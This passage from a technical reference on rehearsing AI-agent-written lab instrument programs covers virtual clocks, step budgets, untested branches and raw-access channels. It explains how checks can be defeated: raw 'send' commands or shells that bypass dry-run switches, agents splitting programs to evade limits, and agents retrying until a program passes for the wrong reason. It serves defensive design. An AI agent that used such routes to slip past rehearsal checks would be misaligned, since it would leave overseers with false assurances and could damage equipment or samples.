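| 66 min | Cooling ends, lid opens, arm collects the plate | 40 °C | 8.5 mL |

Step 4 holds for 30 minutes, but the timeline shows the plate at 65 °C for 33 because the pump runs while the block is already hot. The plate then spends another 5 minutes above 60 °C as it cools. This extra time is easy to miss in the program, and only some reactions would tolerate it.

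A computer can simulate these 66 minutes almost instantly, because the work depends on the number of events and hardly at all on the time between them. In *Functional Simulation of Real-Time Quantum Control Software*, Riesebos and Brown (2022) compared simulated and real run times for ARTIQ, a control system for quantum-physics experiments. Across 14 common trapped-ion experiments, their simulator ran 6.9 times faster than the hardware on average. Experiments with long delays ran up to 26.8 times faster, but one with many operations in a short time ran slower than on the hardware. The bench program has only a handful of events in more than an hour, which makes it an extremely favourable case for simulation.

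Now suppose the agent wrote step 5 as "turn off the heater and wait 25 minutes", and that the real block cools at 0.8 °C a minute:

65 − (0.8 × 25) = 45 °C

In the rehearsal, the interlock allowed the arm to move at minute 66, but at that moment the real block is 5 °C too hot and needs another 6 minutes and 15 seconds to cool. The real run must therefore check the interlock again, using the real thermometer, just before the arm moves.

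An error like this is easy to make because a block loses heat more slowly as it approaches room temperature. A constant cooling rate is therefore only an average, and it depends on the room. If someone measured the 25 minutes in a room at 25 °C, the same wait in a room at 28 °C would leave the block at about 42 °C.

The rehearsal can at least show how much error the program tolerates. A 25-minute wait fails if the cooling is at all slower than modelled, while a 32-minute wait works as long as the cooling rate is at least 0.78 °C a minute. A better program would wait until the thermometer reads 40 °C or less, with a time limit in case it never does.

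The fixed wait also produces a tie, because it ends at the same virtual instant as the block reaches 40 °C. If the software updates the recorded temperature only when it processes the block's event, the order of the two events decides whether the arm may enter. Recalculating the temperature before every check, as in step 3 of the method, removes this tie but doesn't help if the lid finishes opening at the instant the arm arrives.

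Simulation libraries differ in how they order events scheduled for the same time. SimPy's *Time and Scheduling* explains that this Python library processes them in the order they were scheduled, so every run gives the same result. Ciw, a library for simulating queues, picks among them at random to avoid bias. A fixed order is easier to debug, but it could hide a fault that appears only in another order. For an interlock, the rehearsal should probably try both orders and report a failure if either breaks the rule, since two events on a real bench almost never happen at exactly the same time.

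Real equipment may handle two events with the same timestamp differently from the simulator. In Riesebos and Brown's simulator, the second event overwrites the first. On ARTIQ hardware, according to M-Labs' *ARTIQ Real-Time I/O concepts*, some channels do the same, but others discard the second event and carry on, reporting the collision only in a log.

### When one component reads a different clock

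A virtual clock works only if every part of the rehearsed software reads it. An agent's Python script may call the ordinary sleep function or a function that gets the time from the computer, and both calls use the real clock unless the rehearsal replaces those functions.

Suppose the heater's driver uses the real clock and reports a fault if the block takes more than 5 minutes to reach its target. In the rehearsal, the 8 virtual minutes of heating pass in milliseconds, so the driver misses a fault that it will report every time on the bench. The opposite mistake causes false alarms. If a sensor's timeout uses virtual time but the rehearsal reads a real thermometer, the virtual clock may jump 30 minutes ahead during the 50 milliseconds the thermometer takes to respond, and the software will report that a working sensor has failed.

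The robotics framework ROS 2 is designed to allow different clocks. *Clock and Time* (Foote, 2018) describes a design in which one source publishes simulated time, and each node (a program in the robot's network) follows it if its `use_sim_time` setting is on. Hardware drivers can use a separate steady clock, because a physical device with its own timeout can't be fast-forwarded. Foote expects those drivers to use steady time only internally and to use the shared clock when they communicate with other nodes.

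Each node has its own clock setting, which is a weak point. In *Ros2*, a thread on the Open Robotics forum, Martin Oehler called this a major design flaw because it's easy to forget a plugin or a display tool, whereas the original ROS had one setting for everything. Another developer in the thread runs a script at launch that checks whether all the nodes agree. This is an easy precaution for any dry run, but it misses some cases. Project Chrono's *Time Synchronization and Sim-to-Real Best Practices*, a guide for users of a physics simulator, warns about a ROS timer that always follows the real clock, whatever the node's setting, and describes control loops built on this timer as the most common source of timing mismatches between simulation and reality.

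In a 2024 log from *Moveit2 on Isaac Sim with custom robot( turtlebot lime)*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a clock mismatch caused a motion planner to abort a motion. The planner ran on system time and required the arm's joint positions from within the last second. Its clock read 1,729,667,213 seconds, but the latest positions from the simulator were stamped 148.58 seconds. Switching to simulated time removed the error, although the user had to fix other problems before the arm would move.

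That was a safe failure, but the reverse would be worse. If the planner's clock read 148 seconds and the sensor stamped its data with system time, the calculated age would be a huge negative number. A check that required only an age of less than 1 second would accept the data however old they were.

Speeding up virtual time can also set off a watchdog, a timer that stops a machine if its software fails to finish a task on time. The simulated factory controller in Siemens' *S7-PLCSIM Advanced* (2024) uses a virtual clock for the user's program, including the watchdog on each program cycle, and a real clock for communication with engineering software. Speeding up the virtual clock doesn't make the computer calculate any faster, so a cycle that normally fits its limit may exceed it in virtual time and stop the controller. Siemens recommends increasing the speed gradually.

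Relaxing the watchdog avoids these false stops but leaves the real limit untested. Slides from Siemens (2017) show that the simulator ignored the project's cycle limit by default and allowed one minute instead. MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, warns that in its bin-picking example, a simulator running well below real speed can make the arm miss its trajectory's end time and trigger ROS timeouts.

### How existing systems keep time

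Project AirSim, a drone simulator, lets the user choose how simulated time advances. Project AirSim's *Simulation Clock* recommends a "steppable" clock for most work. This clock advances by a fixed amount on each pass through the simulation, 3 milliseconds in the standard example, so a slow computer does not change the step size. The user can pause it, or set the step to zero so that time moves only on command. The alternative, a real-time clock, advances by the amount of real time that has passed. It can't be paused and its runs aren't exactly repeatable, but it suits tests that involve a person or real hardware.

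Steps of 3 milliseconds are reasonable for a drone because the forces on it change constantly. The bench's 66 minutes would take 1.32 million such steps, and during nearly all of them a block would be holding at 65 °C or slowly cooling. Jumping from one event to the next therefore suits the bench much better.

In ROS 2, each node receives simulated time in messages, so its clock lags by the amount simulated time advances while a message is in transit. Foote points out that this lag grows with both the message delay and the speed of the simulation. If the 66 minutes passed in one second, a 1-millisecond delay would put a node about 4 virtual seconds behind. A fast rehearsal should therefore run in what Project Chrono calls lock-step, where the simulation waits for the controller's reply before advancing the clock.

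ARTIQ's timeline cursor schedules real hardware, though it looks a lot like a virtual clock. When the program executes an instruction to switch a device, it places the switch on a timeline at the cursor's position rather than switching the device immediately. A delay moves the cursor forward. In M-Labs' example of a 2-microsecond pulse, the program schedules "on" with the cursor at 7,000 nanoseconds, moves the cursor to 9,000 and schedules "off". The hardware sends each signal when the real clock reaches its timestamp.

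Because ARTIQ programs already keep their own time, Riesebos and Brown could simulate them by replacing the cursor and the device drivers. Consecutive delays add up. For a block of parallel operations that starts at *t* and contains delays *d*₀ to *d*ₙ, the cursor finishes at:

*t* + max(0, *d*₀, …, *d*ₙ)

They report that the simulated length of an experiment was 97.9% accurate on average. That figure depends on using one setting for experiments that buffer their incoming data and another for those that don't, a rule they chose after looking at the errors. Using a single setting for every experiment raised the average error from 2.1% to 3.6% or 4.4%, depending on which setting was used. When the simulated drivers were inaccurate, they nearly always took less time than the real ones.

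Even a 2.1% error in the predicted run time could matter on the bench. If the real run took 2.1% longer than the modelled 66 minutes and all the extra time was in the cooling, the block would still be above 41 °C after the 25-minute wait. Accuracy over the whole run is useful for booking an instrument, but the interlock depends on how accurately the model predicts the cooling time.

Agilent's VWorks software replaces its default task times with measured averages only if the run with empty labware processes as many plates at once as the protocol allows. For the BenchCel robot, the software assumes each movement takes 16, 10 or 4 seconds at slow, medium or fast speed, and Agilent warns that these figures are also averages.

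Average times suit Agilent's purpose, which is mainly to find deadlocks, idle robots, and plates that spend unequal times at a critical step. They are a poor basis for the arm's interlock, because many real runs will be slower than average. A rehearsal of the bench should use the longest cooling time measured, preferably with a full plate, since an empty one holds less heat.

### Delays that virtual time leaves out

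A virtual clock advances by the durations in the model, so it can't reveal a delay that nobody modelled. In ARTIQ, for example, the hardware raises an "underflow" error if the processor falls behind and tries to schedule a signal for a time that has already passed. Underflow depends on how quickly the processor works through the program. Riesebos and Brown say their simulator can't accurately predict it, and that doing so would need a much slower simulation of the processor itself.

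Lock-step leaves out the time the controller spends computing. Project Chrono's example is an image-recognition step that takes 50 milliseconds. Lock-step freezes the simulated world during that step, while a real robot's surroundings would keep moving. The omission is larger with a live AI agent, because a language model can take many seconds to respond. Project Chrono suggests running the simulation at real speed or slower when delays matter, but this gives up the main advantage of virtual time.

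Jitter, the small variation in when messages arrive, is also missing from a lock-step rehearsal. Project Chrono notes that if the simulation runs freely beside a separate controller, a command can arrive a step or two earlier or later from one run to the next. But that jitter comes from the simulation's own computer and network, and jitter on the bench could be quite different. Siemens' simulator hides even long interruptions, because both of its clocks stop if Windows suspends it and later resume together, whereas on the bench the pump keeps running when the control computer freezes.

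How much a delay matters depends on the device. The revised program leaves 1.5 mL of room in the vessel, so the command to stop the pump could arrive a minute late without causing an overflow. But an arm moving at half a metre a second travels 5 centimetres during a delay of a tenth of a second, enough to hit the lid.

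## Step budgets and untested branches

With a virtual clock, waits take no real time, but a program can still get stuck waiting for something that will never happen. The safer version of step 5 keeps reading the thermometer until the block is at or below 40 °C. If the agent leaves out the time limit and the simulated temperature never falls, the program keeps checking it every 10 virtual seconds until someone stops the rehearsal.

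Nobody can write software that solves this by inspecting any given program and reporting whether it would ever finish. This is the halting problem, and the argument goes back to Alan Turing in 1936. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own text, then loops forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will loop. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no checker can be right about all programs.

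Many programs are still easy to check for whether they end, such as the seven steps with fixed waits, which do. A loop that depends on a measurement is harder to check, because the number of repeats depends on the equipment as well as the code. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, which describes a control system at Duke University, acknowledges that checking the code in advance can't in general establish that such a loop ends.

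A rehearsal therefore needs a step budget, a maximum number of steps after which it stops and reports that it did not finish. Linux does something similar with small programs that users load into the core of the operating system. According to eBPF Docs' *Verifier*, a component called the verifier must first establish that the program ends, and it inspects at most 1 million instructions. This check also rejects some good programs. LWN, a Linux news site, notes that the verifier sometimes can't confirm that a loop ends even though the program is correct and safe.

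### When the budget runs out

A rehearsal with a budget has three possible outcomes:

- **Finished without a violation:** the program reached its last step and every check passed.
- **Violation found:** at least one check failed.
- **Budget exhausted:** the rehearsal stopped before the program ended, and no check had failed by then.

Software could easily count "budget exhausted" as a pass if the list of violations is empty. Suppose someone rehearses the agent's original program, with its 5 minutes of pumping, and the simulated thermometer is frozen at 25 °C. The program waits in step 2 for 65 °C until the budget runs out. It never reaches step 3, so the rehearsal never calculates that the vessel would hold 11.5 mL. The report would correctly list no violations, but the vessel would overflow in the real run.

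Kani, a tool that checks programs written in Rust, handles this well. In an example from Kani's *Loops, unwinding, and bounds*, the tool reaches its limit on a loop and reports one failed check, which is the check on the limit itself. It marks the other 66 checks as "undetermined" and the whole verification as failed. Without the limit, Kani never produces a result.

A rehearsal can exhaust its budget because the program contains a faulty loop, the simulated readings are unrealistic, or the budget is too small. For example, a rehearsal that returns the block's last real temperature will get stuck in step 2 even if the program is correct. To help distinguish these causes, the record should name the step where the budget ran out and give the last reading, as in "1,000 reads, all in step 2, last value 25 °C".

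### What to count

Suppose the program polls the thermometer (reads it at a regular interval) every 10 seconds while the block heats, holds and cools.

| Wait | Virtual duration | Reads |
|---|---|---|
| Heat from 25 to 65 °C | 8 min | 48 |
| Hold at 65 °C | 30 min | 180 |
| Cool from 65 to 40 °C | 25 min | 150 |
| Total | 63 min | 378 |

The 3 minutes of pumping need no reads. A budget of 1,000 reads leaves plenty of room for this program. If the thermometer is frozen at 25 °C, the program spends the whole budget in step 2:

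1,000 × 10 s = 10,000 s

That is about 2 hours 47 minutes of virtual time.

A device step is any call to a device, including a read. A limit on device steps doesn't catch every runaway program, because some faults involve very few calls. The table compares this limit with limits on virtual duration and on agent turns, which are the rounds in which the model responds.

| Fault | Device-step limit | Virtual-duration limit | Agent-turn limit |
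|---|---|---|---|
| The program polls a frozen thermometer every 10 seconds | Stops it | Stops it | No effect |
| The program holds for 30 hours instead of 30 minutes, as a single wait | No effect | Stops it | No effect |
| The program polls a frozen thermometer with no delay between reads | Stops it | No effect, if reads take no virtual time | No effect |
| The agent keeps revising a program that keeps failing | No effect | No effect | Stops it |

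None of the three limits will stop a loop that only calculates, without calling a device or waiting, so the rehearsal also needs a timeout on the computer's real clock.

*LabCompiler* (2026) describes a system that repairs written laboratory protocols before turning them into machine actions. It allows at most 12 rounds of revision, then treats the protocol as unresolved. Such a limit saves computing time and also matters for safety, because an agent with unlimited attempts may eventually find a version that passes for the wrong reason. For example, the bench's checks would accept a program that pumped nothing.

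### Carrying the limit into the real run

Someone who approves a rehearsal with 378 reads and one pump command has approved a run of about that size. If nothing limits the real run, a loop that ended promptly in the rehearsal can repeat on the bench for as long as the real sensor's readings keep it going. The approved count should therefore cap the real run. Chainlink, which provides software for blockchains, already has a simulator that can enforce the same time, memory and rate limits as its live service, according to its *Testing Production Limits*. On the bench, the control software would have to apply the rehearsal's limits to the real run.

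A cap of exactly 378 reads would be too strict. At the slower cooling rate of 0.8 °C a minute, step 5 needs 188 reads instead of 150, which brings the total to 416, so the run would stop 38 reads early. It is better to base the budget on the slowest acceptable run. If heating and cooling both took twice as long as modelled, the program would need 96 + 180 + 300 = 576 reads, so 600 would be enough.

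A budget that is too low rejects correct programs, and people then find ways around it. On Linux, a program can pass control to another program that the verifier checks separately, and eBPF Docs describe splitting programs this way as a popular way to avoid the limit. An agent could likewise split a procedure in two. If the second rehearsal started from the original 4 mL rather than the volume left by the first, the overflow might not appear in either half.

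Running the checks less often also saves steps, but it can miss failures. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compilation Is Not Correctness* on AI-written programs for factory controllers, which repeat their logic in cycles called scans. They found 157 failures when they compared the outputs with those of a reference program after every scan, but missed 34 of them when they checked only every fifth scan. For a rehearsal, it is safer to replace the polling with a single "wait until 40 °C" command, which saves hundreds of steps and still lets the software check every event.

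A budget that is too high does almost no harm in a rehearsal but can ruin a sample in the real run. Suppose the thermometer's reading stuck at 25 °C while the heater kept working. The block would reach 65 °C after 8 minutes and then keep the plate at that temperature for more than two and a half hours before the program used up its budget of 1,000 reads.

Separate limits for each loop reduce this problem. CBMC, which checks C programs, offers them alongside a general limit, as the CPROVER Manual's *Understanding Loop Unwinding* explains. On the bench, a limit of 96 reads for heating would end the wait after 16 minutes. The limit on pump commands should be exact because each extra command adds liquid, whereas extra reads are harmless. When the real run reaches a limit, the control software should also switch off the pump and heater, since ending the script alone would leave the block at 65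 °C.

### Ten measurements, 1,024 paths

A rehearsal that finishes within its budget has followed only one path through the program. Each yes-or-no measurement can double the number of paths, so ten of them give up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If one rehearsal takes a tenth of a second, trying all of these takes under two minutes. Trying every path would take more than a day with twenty measurements and more than three years with thirty.

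A loop can cause trouble even with far fewer paths. Suppose the bench gains a sensor that measures the reagent's concentration in the vessel, and the agent adds a rule after step 3 to pump another 1.5 mL and read again whenever the reading is low.

| Low readings in a row | Volume in the vessel |
|---|---|
| None | 8.5 mL |
| One | 10 mL, exactly full |
| Two | 11.5 mL, an overflow |

If the simulated sensor returns a good reading, the rehearsal never reaches the extra pumping, and every check passes. Two low readings are enough to cause the overflow, and a weak batch of reagent could easily produce them.

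In the Duke system, an agent writes control programs for experiments on trapped ions. Some programs detect an ion's state by counting the photons it emits. The simulator always returns a count of zero, which represents a dark ion, so a program that branches on the count takes the same branch in every rehearsal. A separate check rejects scripts that recognisably branch on a measurement, but it can miss a branch that depends on the measurement through intermediate variables. This gap did not affect the calibrations that the agent ran at Duke, because those programs fixed every hardware operation before taking a reading.

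Opentrons' plate reader also returns zeros in simulation, according to the company's *Absorbance Plate Reader*. Real readings run from 0.0 to 4.0, and a protocol can use them to decide its later steps, so the simulation tests only the lowest possible value. Under the bench's new rule, a constant zero would happen to expose the overflow because the program would keep adding reagent, but it would hide the problem if the rule added liquid when a reading was high.

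Cruvero's *Playground and Simulation*, a guide to testing AI agents, describes a dry-run mode that invents a result for each tool call, in which every number is 0, every yes-or-no answer is "true" and every list is empty. A program that checked whether the bench's lid was open would always get "true". A program that requested a list of wells to fill would get an empty list, fill no wells and finish without an error. Cruvero does, however, mark each result as coming from a dry run.

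### Trying more of the paths

The simplest remedy is to run several rehearsals with chosen readings. For the new rule, these could be "good", "low, good" and "low, low, good", and the last would reveal the overflow. Cruvero's scenario mode lets a tester specify the result of each call, and its chaos mode adds random failures, delays and contradictory results. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests AI-written factory programs on a simulated plant under 473 combinations of task and condition across 100 tasks. That averages fewer than five conditions per task, so even a careful test suite covers only some of the possibilities. An agent that overlooked a second low reading when writing the program may also overlook it when choosing the tests.

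Assuming worst-case sensor readings removes some of the guesswork. If the concentration sensor always returns "low", a single rehearsal reaches the overflow after two repeats. But the worst reading depends on the check, so each check may need its own rehearsal. For the arm's interlock, the worst temperature is a high one, and a thermometer that always reads 65 °C would keep the program in step 5 until the step budget ran out. Some worst cases are also physically implausible, such as a concentration that stays low however much reagent is added, and these can cause false alarms.

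Bounded model checking covers all the readings at once, up to a limit. It treats each reading as unknown and searches for any sequence of readings that breaks a rule. Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, write the search as a formula:

Φ(τ) = E(τ) ∧ ¬P(τ)

Here τ is a candidate run of the program. E(τ) is true if the run is possible under the chosen limits and the assumptions about the program's surroundings, and P(τ) is true if the run obeys the rule. Software called a solver searches for a counterexample, which is a run that makes the whole formula true because it is possible and breaks the rule. If none exists, the rule holds for every run within those limits and assumptions.

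On the bench, the rule is that the volume after *n* repeats must fit in the vessel:

8.5 + 1.5*n* ≤ 10

With a limit of one repeat, the solver finds no violation. With a limit of two, it finds the sequence "low, low". Passing the procedure at one repeat would be misleading, so CBMC can add an unwinding assertion, which checks that the loop must have ended by the time it reaches the limit. At one repeat, the assertion would fail because the sensor could return a second low reading, and the result would be "budget exhausted" instead of a pass.

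The method is practical for small pieces of code. Kolyakov and colleagues ran 2,005 sets of checks from 24 open-source projects, and 97.2% finished within the time and memory limits. The median check took 0.62 seconds. Where developers set loop limits, they usually set small ones. The largest limit in each set had a median of 2, although one reached 1,515. Two sets failed only their unwinding assertions, which means their loop limits were too low.

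A finished check can still prove very little. Kolyakov and colleagues found mistakes in how 35 of the sets stated their rules or assumptions. In one, a faulty assumption ruled out every possible input, so the tool reported success without testing anything. The tools in this study check C and Rust, but many laboratory instrument scripts are in Python. Someone would have to translate the procedure into a form that a solver can use, and might make mistakes. The effort is probably worthwhile for a short decision rule that controls a pump or heater, but less so for a whole procedure.

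A cap is much easier for the repeated addition. If the program may repeat the addition at most once, only two paths remain, and the dry run can try both with the real drivers. The larger volume is exactly 10 mL, so the check passes, but there is no margin if the vessel starts with more than 4 mL. The agent must also specify what happens if the reading is still low after the repeat. Otherwise, the program might continue a reaction that has too little reagent.

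Another option is to stop at each branch and rehearse the next part once the real reading is available. Google's VERID works roughly like this. According to *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, it divides a procedure into command blocks and rehearses each one separately in a digital twin. In one test, an agent had to dilute four dyes to target strengths without knowing how concentrated the stocks were. It planned to measure each dye, then remove some and dilute the rest. The right amounts depended on the measurement, so rehearsing the whole procedure in advance would have meant inventing a concentration.

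On the bench, a rehearsal after the first low reading would start from 8.5 mL and allow another 1.5 mL. After a second low reading, it would start from 10 mL and not allow any more. VERID's simulation gate is automatic, but the same pause could require a person to approve the next block. This would handle unexpected readings well, but an overnight run might wait hours for approval with the plate sitting at 65 °C.

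A reasonable compromise is to allow one repeat, rehearse both paths, and pause for approval only if the second reading is also low. If the chemistry permits, the agent could also put the pumping and concentration check before step 2, so that any wait for a person happens while the block is still at 25 °C.

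## Raw-access channels that can defeat a dry run

So far, every command on the example bench has gone through a driver that the rehearsal can cut off. Suppose the agent needs to flush the tubing into the vessel with 2 mL of liquid after step 3. The pump has a command for dispensing a fixed volume, but its driver accepts only a rate and a duration. The driver also has a function called "send", which forwards any text to the pump, so the agent adds the line `send "dispense 2 mL"` to its program.

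"Send" is a raw-access channel, also called an escape hatch. Such channels take several forms, and some reach much further than others.

| Channel | How it works | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Command passthrough | A driver function forwards any text to its instrument | That instrument |
| Serial write | A program writes directly to the port that a device's cable plugs into | The device on that port |
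| Direct control-system client | A program talks to a facility's control network without going through the server that runs experiments | Every device on the network that accepts its commands |
| Shell | The agent runs any command on the control computer | Anything its user account can operate |
| General code execution | The agent runs any code, usually in Python | Anything open to the process that runs the code |

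Laboratories have good reason to keep these channels, because drivers rarely cover everything an instrument can do and some instruments have no driver at all. *Toward Full Autonomous Laboratory Instrumentation Control with Large Language Models* (2026) describes researchers who had ChatGPT write the control scripts for two instruments, including a moving stage on a USB serial port. Where an interface was non-standard, they added information from the manufacturer's documentation to the prompt. In a setup like this, writing to the serial port is the normal way to move the stage.

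Raw access also helps when something has gone wrong. A technician may need an internal reading that the driver doesn't provide, or need to reset an instrument whose state the driver no longer tracks correctly. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, draw on experience at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility in Illinois. They recommend giving agents ready-made plans for normal work and keeping general device-level access as "a deliberate escape hatch for diagnosis and setup". Their example tools for one X-ray microscope include a coarse scan, a fine scan and a tool that runs Python code. The Python tool is probably meant for analysing images, but its access depends on the permissions of the process that runs it.

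### Why one channel is enough

A clean dry run is supposed to establish that no device received a command, and that every command the program would send passed its checks. The argument that a raw channel undermines both claims goes as follows:

1. A dry run's result covers only the calls that the dry run intercepts and understands.
2. A raw channel carries calls that the dry run doesn't intercept, or that it intercepts without understanding.
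3. A program with access to the channel can therefore send a device a command that the result doesn't cover.
4. So a clean result guarantees nothing about any device that the channel reaches.

The conclusion is slightly too strong, because a program can have access to a raw channel and never use it. The guarantee still holds if someone can confirm that the program makes no raw calls. This is easy with "send", because the driver can count the calls. It is much harder with general code execution, where an empty log doesn't rule out raw calls made by an unlogged route. A person can read a short script and be fairly confident that it makes none, but no automatic check can settle the question for every program, for much the same reason that none can always tell whether any given program will end.

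In another respect the conclusion is too weak, because a raw command can make the rehearsal's checks unreliable even for devices that the channel doesn't reach. Suppose a raw command sets the heater to 70 °C after step 5 and the rehearsal can't interpret it. The carried state still has the block at 40 °C, so the interlock lets the arm in. Nobody has raw access to the arm, but its clearance can't be trusted because it depends on the block's temperature.

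### Where the extra 2 mL goes

The new line in the agent's program can go wrong in two ways. In the first, the rehearsal replaces the driver's ordinary pump command with a recorder but doesn't replace "send", so the text goes to the real pump, which dispenses 2 mL into the vessel while everyone believes they are watching a rehearsal. In the second, the rehearsal blocks the text but has no model of what "dispense 2 mL" means, so it leaves the carried state unchanged.

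| What happens to the raw command in the rehearsal | Real vessel before the run | Final volume in the record | Volume the real run would reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reaches the pump | 6 mL | 8.5 mL | 12.5 mL |
| The rehearsal withholds it but doesn't interpret it | 4 mL | 8.5 mL | 10.5 mL |

The vessel holds only 10 mL, so both overflow. The volume is higher when the command reaches the pump because the pump dispenses the 2 mL twice:

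4 + 2 + 4.5 + 2 = 12.5 mL

Each further rehearsal adds 2 mL. An agent that rehearsed the program three times while fixing an unrelated error would fill the vessel to the brim before the real run began.

A raw command that reaches the pump during a dry run is more alarming than one the dry run withholds without interpreting, but someone at the bench might hear the motor. With the withheld command, the pump stays still and nothing looks wrong until the real run. Blocking the route to the pump prevents unwanted movement, but the record will continue to show 8.5 mL until someone defines the command's effect in the software.

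If nobody does, the software should at least change the vessel's volume to "unknown" after the raw command. The volume could be below 8.5 mL, because the unread text might have reversed the pump. The software should also treat the pump's settings as unknown. A raw command that changed the pump's units, for example, could alter the effect of every ordinary command after it.

### Switches that cover only some of the routes

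A dry-run switch can work perfectly and still leave most of an agent's tools live. Reacher, a server that gives Claude access to remote computers, has a dry-run mode for `ssh_exec`, a tool that runs commands on another machine over an encrypted connection. In this mode, the tool checks each command against a list of blocked commands and a list of permitted directories. If the command passes, the tool returns the command it would have run and the names of the machine and user, without opening a connection. This nearly meets this reference's definition of a dry run.

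But the dry-run mode affects only `ssh_exec`. According to Reacher's documentation, the browser and the tool for fetching outside pages keep working normally. If a laboratory instrument had a control page on the network, an agent could presumably open it in the browser and press a real button during the dry run. The `ssh_exec` record also has the problem of the unread pump command, since it contains the text of each command but no prediction of its effect. Helpfully, the server reads the dry-run setting only when it starts, so the mode can't change during a rehearsal unless the server restarts.

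Machine tools have had partial switches like this for much longer. Yaskawa's *YASNAC PCNC Operating Manual* describes a "machine lock" setting in which the displayed position follows the program while the axes stay still. The M, S, T and B functions, which typically control things like coolant, spindle speed and tool changes, still run normally.

The controller in *Operation Panel Switch Functions* also runs these four types of command while its axes are locked. When the machine returns to its reference point, the lock does not apply to the last part of the movement. But on the controller in *Debugging Part Program*, machine lock blocks both axis commands and auxiliary functions. Anyone who relies on machine lock has to find out which commands it blocks on their particular machine.

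At the Advanced Photon Source, the gap is between programs that share an instrument. BAIT MCP, described by Du and colleagues, lets agents control instruments that use Bluesky. It passes requests to Bluesky's Queue Server, which runs one plan at a time. An agent can check a motor's position during a scan because reads run in the background, but the Queue Server refuses writes until the scan ends because they need the same slot.

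The Queue Server can refuse only the requests it receives. It can't detect an operator moving a motor by hand or a second program writing directly to EPICS, the control system beneath Bluesky at this facility. A dry-run switch in the Queue Server would have the same limit, so a script that opened its own EPICS connection could still move a motor.

Du and colleagues recommend a shared lock, placed as close to the hardware as possible, where commands from agents, notebooks, graphical programs and scripts all pass through. Only the program that holds the lock may operate the instrument. The same point would be a good place for a dry-run switch on any instrument with several control programs. A switch in only one program would still let the others operate the instrument for real, just as an approval prompt on one of the Model Hardware Standard's three control routes does not cover the other two.

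### Queries that change the instrument

Real readings make a rehearsal more accurate, but some queries change the instrument as well as reading from it. In SCPI, a common command language for instruments, queries end in a question mark, so software on a raw channel could easily let them pass and withhold everything else. That filter would also let through the queries that change the instrument.

One command that can defeat a dry run is `*ESR?`. Keysight's *IEEE 488.2 Common Commands* traces it to IEEE 488.2, a standard that defines commands shared by many laboratory instruments. The command returns the event status register, a number in which each bit records one type of event. *SCPI Programming Reference* explains that a bit stays set until someone reads or clears the register, so sending `*ESR?` also clears the recorded events.

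Keysight's *IEEE 488 Common Commands* lists the value of each bit in the `*ESR?` reply. A device-specific error adds 8 and an execution error adds 16, so a reply of 24 means that both have occurred. A reply of 128 means that the power has gone off and on since the last read. If nothing new has happened since the last read, the next `*ESR?` returns 0.

Suppose the block's controller follows this standard and returns to its default settings after an overnight power cut. The real program begins by sending `*ESR?` and restores the settings if the reply includes 128. A rehearsal in the morning moves nothing, but it sends the same query to the real controller, receives 128 and clears the register. The real run then receives 0 and leaves the wrong settings in place.

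Other queries do cause movement. *SCPI Command Reference*, a manual for a relay module, documents the self-test query `DIAG:TEST?`, which opens all the module's relays (electrically controlled switches), closes them one at a time, and leaves them all open at the end. If one of those relays supplied the pump, the query could start it briefly. It could also cut the power to a colleague's experiment. On the instrument in Keysight's reference, `*CAL?` performs an automatic calibration before it returns a result. `*OPC?` waits for all pending commands to finish and blocks other commands until they do, which could be a nuisance on a shared instrument.

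A rehearsal therefore can't rely on the question mark to identify harmless commands. For each query, the driver's author or the device's owner needs to record whether it actuates anything, clears anything or delays other commands. The rehearsal can send the harmless queries to the real instrument and answer the rest from the carried state. If nobody has classified a query, it is safest to withhold it and treat the reply as "unknown".

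### What each remedy costs

The table shows how several ways of dealing with a raw channel apply to the pump's "send" function and the extra 2 mL.

| Remedy | Does the pump stay still in the rehearsal? | Does the rehearsal reveal the problem? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the channel | Yes, if no other route exists | The program can no longer contain the command | The agent loses functions that the driver lacks |
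| Refuse raw calls during rehearsal | Yes, for calls that the software intercepts | Yes, if a refusal fails the whole rehearsal | No program with a raw call can pass |
| Replace the channel with typed commands | Yes | Yes, the volume check finds 10.5 mL | A developer must write and test each command |
| Allow only listed commands | Yes, if "dispense" is off the list | Yes, if a refusal fails the whole rehearsal | Someone must maintain the list |
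| Mark the step unverified and require separate approval | Yes, if the rehearsal withholds the command | Partly, because a person must work out the effect | A person's time for every raw step |
| Rehearse where no route to the device exists | Yes | No | Someone must build simulated devices |
| Inhibit actuation in hardware | Yes | No | Someone must operate the switch, and devices may report faults |

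A laboratory can keep the channel while removing it from the agent. At the Advanced Photon Source, an assistant for analysing X-ray diffraction data divides its 60 tools among five specialised agents, and the one that moves motors has no access to the tools that overwrite files. Similarly, a technician could keep "send" for diagnosis without making it available to the agent that writes procedures.

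Refusing raw calls only in the rehearsal is risky if the program can continue after an error. The program could record the refusal, finish with 8.5 mL in the vessel and appear to pass. In the real run, where "send" works, it would add the other 2 mL. Either the refusal has to fail the whole rehearsal, or the real run has to refuse raw calls too.

### Typed commands and permitted lists

A typed command has a name, a fixed set of arguments and a permitted range for each. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* describes 30 such commands for microscopes. When someone told the agent to tilt the stage to 95 degrees, the server rejected the call before it reached the adapter that communicates with the instrument, because the limit is 80. The agent then suggested an angle within the range. If an agent calls a function that the instrument's adapter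 doesn't provide, the server reports that it is unsupported. A developer could use those reports to decide which commands to add next.

For the pump, the developer would write a "dispense volume" command and specify that it adds the requested amount to the vessel. The rehearsal could then do the calculation that it missed before:

8.5 + 2 = 10.5 mL

It would refuse the step only if the developer has specified the command's effect as well as its range, and this extra work is easy to leave out.

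The microscope paper deliberately calls its method "bounded execution" rather than safety. The bridge to a vendor's software trusts its caller and by default accepts connections from the same computer. This is reasonable if only the checked tools run there. If the agent also has a shell or a general Python tool on that computer, the range checks no longer cover every path to the microscope.

A list of permitted commands takes less work than a full set of typed commands, and is usually safer than a list of blocked commands such as Reacher's, because it refuses any command that nobody thought of. Du and colleagues suggest enforcing such a list in an EPICS gateway, a program that sits between the agent's computer and the control system. By default, the gateway would let the agent read a chosen set of values and write none. It would allow writing only to the values that a task requires. The restriction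 applies whichever program the agent runs, and changing the agent's code can't remove it.

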